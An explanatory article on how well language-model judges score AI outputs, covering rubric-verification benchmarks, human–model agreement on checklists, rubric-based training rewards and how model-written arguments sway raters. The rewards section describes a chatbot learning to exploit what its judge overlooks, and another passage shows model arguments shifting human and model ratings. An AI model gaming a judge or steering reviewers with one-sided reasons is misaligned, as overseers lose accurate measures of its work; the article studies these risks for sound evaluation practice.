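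The judges did reasonably well compared with people without specialist training. With a single prompt, GPT-4.1 came about 3 percentage points closer to the experts' essay scores than three administrative assistants did, at less than a thousandth of the cost. It also came closer than three research assistants on the biology answers, but that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between graders. All five judges now lag far behind the best models, and none was a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before replying). Neither kind of prompt asked the judge to consider facts, impact and reasons in turn, so the results don't show how that sequence would perform.

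### Checking items in long records

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM judges on individual rubric items rather than overall scores. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 cases, each with an AI output, one rubric item, and a human label for whether the output meets it. The outputs are long research reports and records of AI agents working on code. The coding records average about 49,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

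Two groups of people labelled every case independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. Labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per case.

The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of satisfied items the judge recognised as satisfied and the percentage of unsatisfied items it recognised as unsatisfied. Random guessing gives 50%.

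| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges did about as well as people, but the comparison favours the people. Any label that both groups gave counted as correct, so errors they shared were missed. The items were also easier to judge than many real ones, because Peng and colleagues had removed the roughly 6% that were too subjective or ambiguous, or that nobody could check from the evidence provided.

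One of the judges' mistakes resembles a common human mistake. A coding agent had hidden instructions never to reveal passwords or keys, and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused but mentioned the rule in its explanation. For one item, the judge had to decide whether the agent had avoided quoting its hidden instructions. It answered yes because the agent had refused to reveal the key, which was good behaviour but not the behaviour the item covered.

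Peng and colleagues found that judges erred mainly by accepting an item when the output met only part of it, or by rejecting one because of a requirement that the item didn't contain. Like people, the models differed in strictness, but their strictness also depended on the material. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding records and lenient about research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse. A project that estimated a judge's strictness from one kind of output could therefore adjust the judge's scores for another kind in the wrong direction.

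Giving a judge several items at once saves money because the judge reads the record only once. For research reports, this had small and mixed effects on accuracy. For coding records, all six models tested became less accurate when they judged four or five items in one prompt, often by more than 10 percentage points. This need not contradict the RAND results, where one prompt usually did better, including on long records of agents ordering DNA, because the RAND judges had to give a single overall score, while the judges of coding records had to get each item right.

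The prompt's wording also affected accuracy. Telling the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a team can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will work on another.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority answer improved accuracy, mostly within the first three to five votes. The errors that remained after that were ones the judge made consistently. Different models made mostly different errors. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the errors of two judges overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. A vote from a different model should therefore help more than another vote from the same one.

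### People and a model marking the same checklist

Ji and colleagues tested whether chatbots answer differently when a user gives them a role, such as a cardiologist. Qwen3.5-397B judged the responses using checklists. To check its judgements, three people marked 100 pairs of responses with the same checklists, without knowing which response in each pair came from a chatbot with a role. They made 2,443 judgements of individual checklist items.

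The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa between the judge and each person was 0.69, 0.60 and 0.70, compared with 0.62 between people. The 1-to-5 scores calculated from the judge's marks on the items had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 with those calculated from people's marks.

| What the items covered | Kappa between the judge and each person |
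|---|---|
| Depth of expert knowledge | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Completeness of plans, code and other products | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | 0.49 to 0.63 |
| Suitable tone and format | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Consistent style through a conversation | 0.06 to 0.51 |

Yes-or-no questions did not make style easy to judge. They also did not settle what counts as an unsupported detail, because neither the human raters nor the model judge looked anything up. Ji and colleagues sensibly used the scores for expertise and completeness as measurements and the style scores only as description.

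A model wrote the checklist items, and agreement on how to mark them doesn't show that they were the right items. The study also had no direct scores from the same raters, so it can't show whether the checklist made the judge agree with people more closely.

Judges using the same checklist were not interchangeable either. Ji and colleagues had four models mark the same 200 pairs of responses. Chatbots given a role scored slightly higher for staying consistent about the task through a conversation when Qwen and Gemini were the judges (by 0.11 and 0.12 points out of 5), but lower when GPT and Claude were (by 0.45 and 0.40). Scores for the completeness of products rose by about half a point with all four judges.

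### Using the judgements as rewards

A developer can have a judge apply a rubric to each new response during training and reward the chatbot according to the result, instead of training a reward model on people's preferences. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) used this method in safety training. A language model judged whether short statements about a response were true, such as that it contained an apology or was judgemental towards the user, and OpenAI combined the results with the score from an ordinary reward model.

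Developers now use rubrics for much more open-ended work. Peng and colleagues describe them as standard for training and testing agents. A developer can change what a model learns by editing a rubric item, without collecting thousands of new preferences. But every response needs a new judgement, so the judge has to be cheap to run. Training can also amplify the judge's mistakes.

Suppose a judge passes an item whenever an answer mentions the right topic. One answer about leftover rice explains how soon to refrigerate it and why reheating doesn't make old rice safe. Another says only that users should "consider cooling times and food-safety risks". The judge passes both, so training on its ratings would not teach the chatbot to prefer the more useful answer. Having the judge vote several times would not help, because it would make the same mistake each time.

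A developer can look for such mistakes by having people check a sample of the highest-reward responses from late in training, when the chatbot has had time to learn what the judge overlooks. Evaluating the finished chatbot with the same judge would miss these mistakes.

### When a model supplies some of the steps

A project can divide the work between a model and a person. The arrangements below carry different risks.

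| What the model does | What the person does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the answer into claims | Checks each claim | A claim may lose an important condition |
| Finds evidence | Decides whether it supports the claim | The person may not look for evidence the model missed |
| Suggests a label and gives reasons | Accepts or changes the label | The reasons may persuade the person of something false |
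| Labels everything | Checks disputed labels and a random sample | Different models may share an error |

Helping raters find evidence leaves the verdict to them but doesn't always make it more accurate. Krishna and colleagues found this with highlights chosen by an algorithm.

Written reasons can change a rater's verdict. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), people rated how plausible answers to everyday questions were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it. For example, one question was where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the answer was "bedroom". The argument against it was that people in many households share a bedroom and may not have much privacy there.

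For each of 200 answers, five human raters saw only the argument for it, five saw only the argument against it, and five saw both. Half the answers were correct answers from two standard tests, and half were wrong alternatives.

| Answers | With the argument for | With the argument against | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, correct | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social situations, wrong | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
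| General knowledge, correct | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General knowledge, wrong | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

An answer's average rating changed by 0.6 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale depending on whether people saw the argument for it or against it. The arguments contained no new evidence about the situation, and the questions needed only common sense, so people could have relied on their own judgement.

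Arguments in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44, compared with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no argument. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers begin to doubt something obvious when somebody argues for it. This comparison is less reliable than the one between arguments, because the earlier ratings were not part of the new experiment.

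Seventeen language models also changed their ratings when they read the arguments. On average, arguments in favour of an answer raised the models' ratings of both correct and wrong answers. If a project passes one model's reasons to another for review, the second model may therefore defer to them as a person would.

The participants were not rating AI outputs, and GPT-4o had instructions to argue for one side. A model that tries to give balanced reasons might influence raters less. However, showing arguments on both sides did not restore the original ratings, and it left ratings of correct answers about 0.7 points lower on average than with no argument. The direction of the effect is still a good reason to have people record their own label before they see a model's.

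Using models to decide which items people should check avoids this problem if the people don't see the models' labels. Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no items wrong, and both are wrong on 20% of the items that at least one gets wrong. They disagree on about 13% of all items and make the same mistake on about 3%. If a person settles the disagreements correctly, the error rate falls from 10% to about 3%, and the person checks about one item in every seven or eight.

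### Accepting a score and agreeing with it

Some projects test a model judge by showing people its scores and asking whether they are acceptable. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues did this in July 2026 for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, but they also collected independent scores. Their benchmark has 615 questions based on business-school cases, such as whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who works badly with colleagues. A model turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked AI-written answers against it. An answer's score was the share of checklist items it met.

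Three people with experience of grading business students each wrote their own checklist and scored the answer before they saw the automatic checklist or score. They then judged the automatic versions. The published results cover ten answers that all three people scored:

- They rated all of the automatic checklists acceptable or mainly acceptable.
- They rated 96% of the automatic scores acceptable or mainly acceptable.
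- In 74% of cases, they preferred the automatic score to their own or considered the two equally good.
- The automatic scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the scores people had given independently.

The 96% and the 0.54 measure different things. Suppose Ruth gives an answer 60 out of 100, Daniel gives it 85, and the judge gives it 75. Ruth and Daniel may both accept the 75, and might also have accepted a 70 or an 80, since they know that grading is partly a matter of opinion. The acceptance rate is then 100%, although no two of the three scores match. High acceptance shows that a score falls within the range people will tolerate, which can be wide. Patel and colleagues report that their graders often gave the same answer different scores.

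Seeing the judge's score may also have changed what the graders considered reasonable. A grader might prefer that score for a good reason, such as noticing that the automatic checklist includes a point they overlooked, or might simply assume that the software was more thorough, and the 74% doesn't separate these cases. The independent scores avoid this problem because people gave them before seeing the judge's, but the correlation of 0.54 is based on only ten answers, so its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.9.

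The automatic scores may still be good enough for comparing systems, though the evidence for trusting the label on a particular answer is weaker. Patel and colleagues had three small models from different companies mark the answers of three AI systems to all 615 questions. The three models ranked the systems in the same order overall, but they agreed on the order for only 35% of the individual questions.

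A project can make an acceptance test more informative by secretly raising or lowering some scores by 15 points and checking whether people accept those almost as often as the real ones. Researchers tested translation reviewers in the same way, using false marks.
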